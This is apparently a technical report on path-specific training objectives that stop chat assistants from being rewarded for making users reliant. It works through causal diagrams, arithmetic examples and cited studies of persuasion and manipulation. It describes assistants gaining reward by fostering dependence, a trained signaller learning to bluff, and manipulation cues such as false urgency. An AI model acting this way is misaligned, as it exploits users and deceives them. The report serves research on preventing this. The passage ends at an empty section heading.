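# Path-specific objectives for multi-turn conversations, where the user's replies are shaped by the assistant

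## Background: causal diagrams, path-specific effects and conversations

A path-specific objective is a training target that rewards an action only for its effects through approved causal paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed it for AI systems that can score well by changing their users, such as a recommender that makes users' tastes easier to predict. Chat assistants can also score well this way, because what a user writes depends on what the assistant wrote before.

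Suppose a woman asks an assistant why a formula in her spreadsheet returns an error. The assistant sends back a corrected formula without an explanation. She pastes it in and replies that it works, and the assistant offers to fix any others. In her third message, she sends another formula with the same mistake and asks the assistant to fix it too. If the first answer had explained the mistake, she would have fixed the second formula herself and not sent that message.

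Let R_t be the user's message at turn t and A_t the assistant's answer. R_3 is an input that the assistant has to act on, and it is good evidence of what the user needs and has not understood. R_3 is also an outcome, since A_1 helped to cause it. A developer who rewards long sessions (a session is one conversation, from the user's first message to the last) therefore rewards A_1 partly for producing R_3, and an answer that leaves the user dependent can receive a higher reward than one that leaves her able to manage alone. Yudkowsky (2016) makes the general point in *User maximization* that telling an AI to maximise a quantity that includes a user interaction means telling it to optimise the user.

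Explaining the formula also changes her later messages, and she asked for an explanation, so it would make no sense to remove all influence. The objective should reward this kind of influence and not the other, using tools from the theory of causation.

### Causal diagrams, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal diagram consists of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, while everything else stays fixed, can change the second. *Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues) gives the example of an arrow from a sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. Turning the sprinkler on today will make the grass greener tomorrow, but making the grass green does not affect the sprinkler. Setting a variable directly like this, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, is called an intervention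 and is usually written do(X = x).

Interventions matter because chat logs alone can mislead. Users who receive long explanations may ask harder follow-up questions because the explanations taught them something, or because experts tend to elicit long explanations and ask harder questions anyway. A developer can distinguish these two possibilities by choosing the explanation length at random.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. Evaluating it takes a more detailed model, called a structural causal model, in which a fixed function determines each variable from its causes and from background circumstances. In the garden, the background circumstance is rain, which has a probability of 30%. The gardener runs the sprinkler exactly when it does not rain, and the grass turns green if it gets water from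 either source. Suppose that today the sprinkler is on and the grass is green, and we want to know whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. Since the sprinkler is on, it cannot be raining, so the probability of rain drops from 30% to zero. With the sprinkler off and the weather still dry, the grass would not have been green. If we knew nothing about the day, we would predict a 30% chance of green grass after the same intervention.

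The question about the spreadsheet has the same structure. We keep the user as she was that day, including her skills and her deadline, replace A_1 with a different answer, and work out the resulting R_3. Knowing the functions is the hard part. Hammond and colleagues consider this the main drawback of such models even for simple systems, and nobody has written down the function that maps an explanation to a person's next message.

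A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sorts the variables into decision nodes, which the agent chooses; utility nodes, whose sum it aims to maximise; and structure nodes for everything else, which other authors call chance nodes. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe before it acts. A decision node has no function that determines its value until someone supplies a policy, the rule by which the agent turns its observations into an action. With a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and interventions and counterfactuals work as before. Decision analysts invented influence diagrams to help people make good decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do once trained on a given objective.

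A diagram of a single answer is enough to define the terms. The decision A has arrows to S, the user's understanding, and to Z, her reliance on the assistant. S and Z each have an arrow to Y, the reward. A diagram of a whole session would need several decisions and arrows from one turn to the next.

### Delicate state and stability

S and Z need different treatment. Farquhar and colleagues split the situation into a part the agent may work on, which this report calls the task state (their term is "robust state"), and a delicate state. A state is delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their standard example is a person's political beliefs.

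They list several reasons why a reward may be hard to specify. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, as with political views. A ranking may exist, but the designers cannot be trusted to write it down. The law may forbid the reward; for example, an agent with a target for a share price could be committing market manipulation. A reward can also be unenforceable, if the state in question is the machinery that computes the reward and the agent can alter it. Finally, designers sometimes want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law without weighing the political results.

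Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not remove the incentive to influence it. For example, a developer might reward an assistant only for completed tasks. A reliant user accepts an answer without checking it, and the task then counts as complete, so the user's reliance still helps the assistant earn reward.

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state. This makes the agent safe only if the state is stable, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert does it little harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, requiring someone to type out a full command before deleting a software repository prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder.

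One example of ordinary behaviour with bad results is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable. The paper treats stability as an empirical matter of degree. It suggests that political beliefs may be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. Reliance on an assistant seems less likely to be stable, because people come to rely on anything that answers well, whatever its training rewarded.

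### The control incentive and its test

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more reward. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used diagrams to identify which variables an agent could have an incentive to control. They defined these as the variables the agent would gain from being able to set at will. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that, under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, which it has no way to do. The later definition covers only variables that the agent can affect.

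Formally, let d be an alternative decision and X(d) the value X would take under it. Suppose X is set to X(d) while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. There is a control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility for some d in some situation the agent can meet. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives a simpler description. The agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the reward, there is a control incentive over X.

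A diagram with one decision admits a control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show that for any diagram with such a path, one can choose the functions so that the incentive appears. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, but the presence of a path shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

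In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks that the recommender is trained to collect. The influenced opinions fail the test because they lie on a path from decision to reward, while the user's original opinions pass because the choice of posts cannot affect them. In the small diagram for the assistant, S and Z both lie on paths from A to Y, so training on Y can give the assistant a reason to influence the user's reliance, just as it does for her understanding.

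The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects. If every optimal policy changed X, but X did not affect the reward, there would be no control incentive on X. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, impact incentive, for a tendency to influence something either as a means or as a by-product.

### Path-specific effects

A cause often affects an outcome by several routes at once, and these effects can offset each other. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* discusses a well-known case from the philosophy of causation, in which birth-control pills lower the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy but raise it by producing a chemical in the blood. A trial that measured only the total effect could find almost none, even if the effects along both routes were strong. The path-specific effect along one route is, roughly, how much the cause would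 change the outcome if it acted through that route alone.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives the formal definition of a path-specific effect. The definition uses an action a, a reference action a₀, and the set of arrows that make up the chosen routes. The model is run so that each variable receives the values that follow from a along the chosen arrows, and the values it would have received under a₀ along all other arrows. The path-specific effect is the outcome of this run minus the outcome under a₀.

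This procedure switches routes off, which is different from fixing variables at a chosen level. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The path-specific effect holds his aspirin at the level he would take untreated, which is none, so the drug has no direct effect on him. If he were instead given a set dose of aspirin, the drug would work.

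That choice is very convenient for an assistant. Nobody can say what the right amount of reliance is, and the comparison requires only the amount this user would have had after a reference answer.

### The objective for a single action

Farquhar and colleagues turned the path-specific effect into a training objective. If every path from the action to the reward is approved except those through Z, the score of an action a is the return computed with a in place and Z set to Z(a₀), the value it would have had under the default action a₀. Strictly, the path-specific effect also subtracts the return under a₀, but that amount is the same for every candidate action and does not change their ranking. The diagram for this score has no arrow from the action to Z, so by the path test, an agent trained to be optimal for the score has no control incentive over Z.

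An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let s = 1 if the user understands the fix and z = 1 if she relies on the assistant unduly, and let the expected reward be

E[Y] = 0.2 + 0.4s + 0.3z.

Y might be a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation. Under the reference answer, the user understands with probability 0.5 and relies too heavily with probability 0.2. A certain message raises these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.6, independently of each other.

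- Under the reference answer the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46.
- Under the message it is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.70, so the total effect is 0.24.
- With understanding as under the message and reliance as under the reference answer, it is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.58. The effect through understanding is 0.12.
- With the two the other way round it is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58, so the effect through reliance is also 0.12.

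Ordinary training credits the message with 0.24, while the path-specific objective credits it with only the 0.12 that comes through understanding. Besides halving the reward, this can change the ranking of answers, which matters more. We will call this message the polished fix and compare it with two rival answers.

| Answer | Chance of understanding | Chance of undue reliance | Expected reward | Total effect | Credited effect |
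|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Polished fix | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Worked explanation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fix with advice to check it | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Training on the plain reward favours the polished fix, whereas training on the credited effect favours the worked explanation, which teaches her more and leaves her reliance unchanged.

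The two parts add up to the total here because the reward has no term that multiplies understanding by reliance. Pearl shows that the parts add up in linear models but may not in others. If we add 0.1sz to the reward, so that a user who both understands and relies is especially pleased, the total effect of the polished fix becomes 0.278, the effect through understanding 0.126 and the effect through reliance 0.140. These two effects sum to 0.266, and the remaining 0.012 arises only when understanding and reliance change together. The objective excludes this 0.012 because it holds reliance at its reference value.

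### An earlier version

The idea of path-specific objectives predates the name. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised Chris Olah's suggestion to choose an action A that maximises the utility of an outcome C while ignoring any effect that passes through B. For example, if B is the source code that computes the agent's reward, the agent should have no reason to rewrite that code.

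Taylor's formula draws one action from the agent's own usual mix of actions, rather than from an outside reference, and uses it to determine B. It then draws a second action from a candidate mix and works out C from that action and the B already determined. A mix is optimal if no candidate scores higher when the mix itself supplies B. The solution is therefore an equilibrium, which can produce odd results. In Taylor's example, an AI with a shutdown button can shut down at once (worth 10 if the button is pressed and 0 if not), press the button itself and then shut down (5 and 0), make 10 paperclips and cause a human to press the button (0 and 10), or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips (0 and 9). No single action is optimal. Shutting down leaves the button unpressed, in which case making 10 paperclips would have been better, but making them gets the button pressed, in which case shutting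 down would have been better. The only solution is to choose between those two actions by tossing a fair coin. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by taking the default action from outside the policy in training, which also keeps the usual convergence results for learning algorithms valid.

A reader commenting on Taylor's post raised a different problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, and the AI sees the result. The AI ignores it, because the B in its formula comes from a separate, imaginary draw. An assistant built this way would ignore clear signs in a user's message that she had stopped checking anything.

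### Having no incentive to change a state, and keeping it unchanged

An agent trained on the objective of Farquhar and colleagues can respond to such signs, because the objective's default starts from the current delicate state. In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can knock them into a river. An ordinary agent does this and gets 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent scores each plan as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. When it knocked the person into the river by accident, it went on to take the short path, so it used the changed situation even though it had no incentive to cause it.

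An agent trained to keep the delicate state constant would behave differently. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, compare path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving a person's preferences away from where they would have been under some safe baseline action. They write that impact measures "try not to influence" while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". The penalty puts preferences on a path to the reward, so the agent again has an incentive to control them, this time by keeping them from changing. A recommender trained this way would have a reason to stop a user from developing new interests.

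In the last row of the table, advice to check the fix lowers undue reliance from 0.2 to zero. An impact measure would penalise that as a departure from the baseline. The path-specific objective scores that answer 0.12, the same as the polished fix, which triples her reliance. A developer who thinks that less reliance is plainly better will therefore need some other way to achieve it.

An agent that is indifferent to a variable can also influence it by accident. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player learns how to use a mace but also comes to overrate it. No player in the system's data learned one without the other, so its model of purchases may use the knowledge as a proxy for the inflated opinion, in which case the manipulative match still scores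 best. Everitt's team agreed in reply that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. By then they had added the word "instrumental" to the term to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect.

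## Drawing the causal diagram of a conversation

A developer extends the diagram of a single answer to a whole session by copying it once per turn and joining the copies. Modellers call this unrolling.

### Unrolling three turns

Each turn adds the same pieces in the same order.

1. The user begins turn t in a task state S_t and a delicate state Z_t. Both shape her message R_t.
2. The assistant reads the history H_t, which ends with R_t, and writes A_t.
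3. She reads A_t, and her states move to S_{t+1} and Z_{t+1}. These depend on A_t, on both earlier states and on what she herself wrote in R_t.
4. The new states shape her reply R_{t+1}. The reply enters the history H_{t+1}, which the assistant reads before it writes A_{t+1}.

Three rounds, with the outcome Y at the end, give these arrows:

| Variable | Receives arrows from |
|---|---|
| R_1 | S_1, Z_1 |
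| A_1 | R_1 |
| S_2 and Z_2 | S_1, Z_1, R_1, A_1 |
| R_2 | S_2, Z_2 |
| A_2 | R_1, A_1, R_2 |
| S_3 and Z_3 | S_2, Z_2, R_2, A_2 |
| R_3 | S_3, Z_3 |
| A_3 | R_1, A_1, R_2, A_2, R_3 |
| S_4 and Z_4 | S_3, Z_3, R_3, A_3 |
| Y | S_4, Z_4 |

In the spreadsheet session, S_2 represents the fact that the formula works but the woman does not know why, and Z_2 represents her having begun to rely on the assistant. The assistant's offer to fix other formulas, A_2, raises her reliance again before she writes R_3. Y is again a thumbs-up at the end of the session.

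S_t has to include any question the assistant has just asked the user. Otherwise her reply would depend on A_t in a way the table omits, and the diagram would need a direct arrow from A_t to R_{t+1}.

The table also leaves out the user's lasting traits, such as skill and temperament, which affect all her states and messages and the outcome. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of an experimenter who assigns a therapist and an internet troll to a rude chatbot. The therapist soon steers the chat towards civility, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Such different conversations under the same assignment complicate any attempt to estimate effects from transcripts.

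### The routes from the first answer to the outcome

By the table, 96 directed paths lead from A_1 to Y. They are combinations of four basic routes.

Two of these paths extend the routes in the diagram of a single answer. A_1 → S_2 → S_3 → S_4 → Y runs through what the user learned, and A_1 → Z_2 → Z_3 → Z_4 → Y runs through the delicate state. Learning can also affect the delicate state, along S_2 → Z_3, and such mixed paths lead to the recanting witness problem.

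*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provides some evidence for the arrow from learning to the delicate state. Its first study had 15 randomised conditions, combining five models with three kinds of conversation. Attitudes moved more in the conditions where people said they had learned more (r = 0.87). A second study found a similar correlation for attitudes (0.85), but no clear one for behaviour (−0.16). But neither study randomised the learning itself, and people who have changed their minds may be more likely to say they learned a lot. The result for behaviour also suggests that this route may matter less when Y is something the user does than when it is an opinion she reports.

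The first answer also has an effect through the assistant's own later messages, because the assistant reads both the user's reply and what it wrote earlier. One such path is A_1 → Z_2 → R_2 → A_2 → S_3 → S_4 → Y. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how much people can move a model. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue against the views of 266 participants on controversial topics. On a five-point scale, the model's stance moved by an average of 1.19 points without personal information about the participant and 1.48 with it. The participants moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points in the same two conditions, not much more than the 0.75 in a control group that only read a statement. A model's weights do not change during a chat, so its shift had to come through the history it read. Some of the shift may have come from the model dropping its assigned role, which the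 study can't rule out because it had no condition in which the model debated someone who did not push back.

The last route runs through the user's own words, for example A_1 → Z_2 → R_2 → Z_3 → Z_4 → Y. If the woman writes that she is hopeless with formulas, she may come to believe it more firmly. Fresh and Shin do not measure this influence, but include it based on psychological theories of self-signalling and cognitive consistency, in which people adjust their views to fit what they have said and done. Jiang and colleagues found that exchanges where participants told personal stories were the most likely to shift either side's stance. This fits the theories, but a person who tells such a story may already be reconsidering their stance.

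Together, the two routes through later messages should make a conversation more influential than a single text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared chats of two to ten turns with static messages written by the same models. The chats were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the model adapting its arguments and how much came from people having to put their views into words. A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o chats' immediate effect remained. A user can therefore carry Z_4 into her next session even if the assistant has no memory of the previous one.

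### Information links and influence on the user

The arrows into A_1, A_2 and A_3 are called information links and show what the assistant can read. A policy can ignore any of them. The other arrows describe how the user and the outcome respond.

Removing the link from R_2 to A_2 would hide her reply from the assistant, so it would write its second message without knowing whether the formula worked. Its first answer would still affect her reliance, which would affect the rating, so the assistant would still have a reason to foster reliance at turn 1. If the objective instead leaves out the influence of A_1 on her delicate state, the assistant can read everything she writes but gains nothing by making her reliant. This second change affects only how the score is calculated, so A_1 still affects the real user.

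Everitt and colleagues give an example of each remedy. In the first, a university wants to predict applicants' grades without the predictions depending on race. Race affects which high school a student attended, and the predictor uses the high school as an input. Withholding the high school solves the problem, because the problem is what the predictor responds to. In the second, a recommender gains clicks by changing users' opinions, so it needs a different objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, and warn that this model must not include the effect of posts the user has already read.

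Information links also affect what the assistant has reason to make the user write. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. If R_2 only informed the assistant, the assistant would have a reason to ask which spreadsheet program she uses but no reason to coax praise from her. The arrow from R_2 to Z_3 removes this protection, because getting her to write that she could never manage alone may now raise the reward by making her more reliant. Even a purely informational incentive could lead an agent to interrogate people.

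### Treating each turn as a single decision

The path test for control incentives applies to a diagram with one decision, but this diagram has three. Farquhar and colleagues therefore impute a policy to future turns. To score A_1, they assume that A_2 and A_3 will follow the policy the agent currently expects its future self to use. The later answers then become ordinary variables that depend on the history through a fixed rule.

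In that calculation, the information link from R_2 to A_2 acts like any other causal arrow, so A_1's influence through later messages counts as part of its effect. At turn 2, R_2 is given, A_2 is the decision, and only A_3 needs an imputed policy.

The choice of policy affects the score of the first answer. The numbers in this example are invented, and reliance is held at its reference level throughout. The woman understands her mistake with probability 0.2 after a bare fix and 0.7 after an explanation. If she understands it, she repairs the second formula herself; otherwise, she sends it to the assistant. Y is 1 if the second formula ends up working and 0 otherwise.

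- If the imputed policy repairs 90% of the formulas it receives, the bare fix scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 and the explanation 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97.
- If the imputed policy repairs only 50%, the scores are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

The advantage of explaining falls from 0.25 to 0.05 as the later assistant gets better. With an outcome like this one, the incentive to teach shrinks as the assistant becomes more capable during training. The scores also go out of date whenever the policy changes, so the developer has to keep recomputing them.

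### The original multi-step model

Farquhar and colleagues model a simpler setting than a conversation. They use a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state consists of S_t and Z_t. The agent observes both before it acts, and each step can produce a reward. The model needs no separate variable for a reply because the agent already sees the state that a reply would reveal.

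To score the action at step t, the method removes every arrow, from that step onwards, that runs from an action or a task state to the next delicate state, Z. No path then leads from the action to any later Z. The method computes the score as it would for a single action, except that later actions follow the imputed policy and every later Z takes its default value.

In the three-turn conversation, removing only the arrows from actions to delicate states leaves 34 paths from A_1 to Y, and 18 of them pass through a delicate state, including A_1 → S_2 → Z_3 → Z_4 → Y. Removing the arrows from S to Z as well leaves 25 paths, nine of which still reach a delicate state through the user's own words. A conversation therefore also requires removing the arrow from each R_t to Z_{t+1}, which leaves 16 paths, none of which passes through Z. A developer who counts the transcript as part of the task state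 makes this last cut automatically, because an arrow from R to Z is then an arrow from S to Z.

The number of paths does not show how strong they are, and whether to approve all 16 is a separate decision. The cut also starts at the current turn, so it does not remove the effects of earlier answers on Z. Whether these effects can build up over several turns depends on the choice of baseline.

### When the delicate state is hidden

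In dialogue, the assistant sees only the user's reply, which is a noisy sign of her state Z_t. *STALE* (2026), a paper on long-term memory in assistants, describes a message as a fragment of the user's state that also reflects her intent and choice of words at that moment.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) formalise this with two models in *Know You Before You Speak*. A transition model gives the probability of the user's next state, given her current state and the assistant's action. An observation model gives the probability of what she writes, given her state. Different states can produce the same words. For example, a patient who writes "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks" may be worried about side effects, calmly keeping track or thinking of stopping. The transition model has no arrow from the user's words to her next state, so it omits causal paths that run through what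 she has said.

They tested their system on counselling transcripts in which each turn is labelled with the client's stage: not yet considering a change, considering it or preparing for it. The system named the current stage correctly 69% of the time. Its accuracy in predicting the next stage rose from 61% in the opening turns to 76% after turn 10, so a three-turn session falls in the range where it is least accurate. It ran on models with about eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better, but these error rates are high for a choice between three labels. The system used its estimates to choose replies that would move the client towards change, which is the purpose of such counselling, but an assistant could also use the same transition model to increase a user's reliance.

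It can be unclear which arrow explains a change in the user's messages. If the woman's third message asks for the formula without an explanation, she may have wanted this from the start, or she may want it because of the first answer. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) lists five possible sources of a new request: late disclosure, clarification, learning from the answer, correction and a real change of preference. Only some of these involve an effect of A_1 on Z, and the transcript alone is not enough to tell them apart.

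In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues handle partial observation by splitting S_t and Z_t into observed and unobserved parts. Every arrow that led to Z_t now leads to both of its parts, and the cut has to block the paths to both. The proof works as before, but the agent can no longer compute its own score, because the score depends on the unobserved state. A designer who knows that state can compute the score, which is realistic for a simulated user whose reliance is a number in a program. With a real user, the developer has to estimate that reliance.

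The estimate of the value that replaces Z can bring back the incentive that the cut removed if it depends on anything downstream of the action being scored. Suppose a developer scores A_2 and estimates the reference value of Z_3 from the user's actual reply, R_3. A_2 helped to cause R_3, so it can influence a value that was supposed to be fixed. The estimate must use only what came before A_2, or data from other conversations.

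### Choices that change the diagram

A message can be a single node or several, one for each feature, such as its facts, tone and length. The user's state can be split in the same way. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which trains models by simulating users' mental states, keeps a report on each simulated user with separate entries for trust in the assistant, beliefs, values, emotion and the user's opinion of the last answer. Each entry could be a node. With one node per message, a developer cannot tell whether trust came from accurate facts or from flattery, because both effects run along the same arrow from A to Z. Feature nodes can cause a different error, which Fresh and Shin call feature bundling. A chatbot instructed to be civil may also sound more expert and keep people talking for longer, and the developer may attribute the effects of all three to civility.

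The developer must also decide how much of the history to keep. Fresh and Shin keep all of it in their general framework, because a summary that captured everything relevant would be hard to specify and observe. But almost every full history is unique, so the developer usually has no second conversation to show what a different answer would have done at the same point, and can easily mistake a peculiarity of one conversation for an effect of the answer. Summaries of topic or tone make conversations comparable but may delete a real arrow. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested eight language models on task dialogues and found that earlier details still affected a model's actions after the user had changed them. Suppose the woman first asks for an Excel formula and later mentions that she uses another program. A diagram that keeps only her latest request has no arrow from R_1 to A_3. If A_3 contains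 an Excel formula anyway, the developer will attribute it to something other than R_1.

A developer who thinks a thumbs-up measures whether the answer helped may draw an arrow to it from S alone, and the path test will then wrongly rule out a control incentive over Z. In work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a separate variable for the relation between the true situation and the observation that determines the reward. An agent that can change this relation can get more reward without improving the situation. In a conversation, the user's reliance is part of this relation, so the rating also needs an arrow from Z.

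The assistant can also read a rating given in the middle of a session. Utility nodes in a causal influence diagram have no outgoing arrows, so if the thumbs-up after A_1 appears only as a utility node, the diagram omits its effect on A_2. The developer should draw the thumbs-up as an ordinary variable, with an information link to A_2 and an arrow to a separate utility node.

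## Deciding which influence on the user to allow

A causal diagram shows how an answer can affect a user, but the developer still has to decide which of these effects to reward. An assistant is useful largely because it changes what people believe. The simplest rule, treating everything about the user as delicate, would not reward the assistant for changing her, so it would have no reason to explain the spreadsheet formula.

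### Removing all influence: two games

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests this rule in two small games. In each, a signaller has private information, and a target sees only the signaller's move before making its own.

In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

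With ordinary training, the signaller learns to defend every time, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. This bluff earns the signaller 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. If the signaller retreated when weak, the target would attack, and the signaller's average would fall to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

The bluff counts as deception under a definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli. An agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the agent does not believe it. The definition relies only on behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the statement was false. It intends an outcome if it would accept a different policy were that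 outcome guaranteed anyway. A weak signaller that was certain to escape attack would retreat, earning 3 instead of 2, so it defends in order to prevent the attack.

Sahbane and colleagues then trained the signaller on a path-specific objective that leaves out the arrow from its move to the target's decision. The signaller now gains only from the action that suits its type, so it learns the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

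In the second game, a number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The signaller sees X and reports a number, and the target sees only the report before betting on X. The signaller earns something if the bet is right. In one round out of ten, which only the signaller can recognise, it earns more if the target bets on the next number up (0 follows 2). The signaller's best policy is to tell the truth in ordinary rounds and lie in the special ones. The target's best policy is still to trust the reports, since they are right 90% of the time.

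Here the signaller can earn a reward only by influencing the bet. Without that influence, every report scores the same, so the signaller learns nothing and the target gets no information about X.

The researchers compared this with shielding, in which training starts from a policy known to be safe. When training finds a better policy, a program checks it for deception in every possible situation and accepts it only if it finds none. Shielding reached the best honest policy in both games. But the first game has only two possible situations and the second has six, while nobody could list every situation that might arise in a conversation. The games also last a single move, and the target's policy never changes. The check detects only false beliefs, so an assistant that flattered or pressured users without misleading them would pass.

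The second game also shows why removing arrows may be too crude. True and false reports affect the bet through the same arrow, so a developer has to keep or remove both effects together. To separate them, the developer needs either a more detailed diagram that splits the user's state or the message, or a standard from outside the diagram, such as what the user would endorse.

### Splitting the user's state

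In their simulation of a content recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interest in each topic as delicate state and users' loyalty to the platform as task state. They assumed that a recommender should not try to change people's tastes but may earn their loyalty with good service. For an assistant, the corresponding split would put the user's understanding in the task state, and the user's preferences, mood and reliance on the assistant in the delicate state.

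This split is convenient because the developer makes it once for all users and does not have to classify messages. But the same variable can be delicate in one product and not in another. Loyalty to a recommender is much like reliance on an assistant, which a developer may well want to treat as delicate.

Preferences are also hard to separate from understanding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats changes that come from learning as the easier case, because an assistant can aim for what the person would prefer if they were better informed. This standard does not help when preferences drift or an experience transforms someone, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. A saver might move his money into shares because he has learned about inflation, or because he has come to enjoy taking risks. A developer might approve only the first change. If both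 happen at once, a separate problem is whether the effect of the approved change can be computed.

Some users may have no settled preference to protect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, even though the two figures carry the same information. If a user has never thought about financial risk, asking how much risk he wants to take may shape his answer.

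The developer also has to infer the user's state from the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people talked to manipulative and non-manipulative assistants about everyday questions, and language models tried to predict how far their beliefs would shift. Predicted and actual shifts had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5, and the models made systematic errors in estimating the size of the shifts. A reward based on such estimates would often credit an answer for a change that did not happen.

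### Splitting the message

Classifying messages is attractive because a developer can read every message but cannot observe the user's state. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons that they are free to weigh. Manipulation bypasses their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

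To measure manipulation, they looked for eight cues in a model's messages:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making the user doubt their surroundings
- making the user doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In a causal diagram, evidence and cues would be separate features of A_t. The developer would keep the arrows from the evidence to the user's state and remove the arrows from the cues to that state.

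The study suggests this would leave much of a model's influence intact. Its 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, or read one-sided information cards. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, its instructions told it to use manipulative cues. In the other, they did not mention cues and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

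In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a cue in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions changed more people's views than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, but the model may have resorted to them when people were already resisting. The version with few cues still advanced a hidden goal about as effectively, mostly through messages that a filter for cues would have passed.

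A model might also learn to avoid the listed cues and still manipulate the user. *CogManip* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 goals such as steering the user towards a particular option or making the user more dependent, and suggests that such goals may lead a model to replace explicit manipulation with more covert emotional control. Some messages also fit both categories. For example, "Most people your age save more than this" may be a useful fact, but it also pressures the user to conform.

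There is still a reason to remove the cues. Akbulut and colleagues argue that attempted manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails, because the attempt does not respect their ability to decide for themselves. On this view, a developer should not reward false urgency even if it does not change what users do.

### Judging by what the user would endorse

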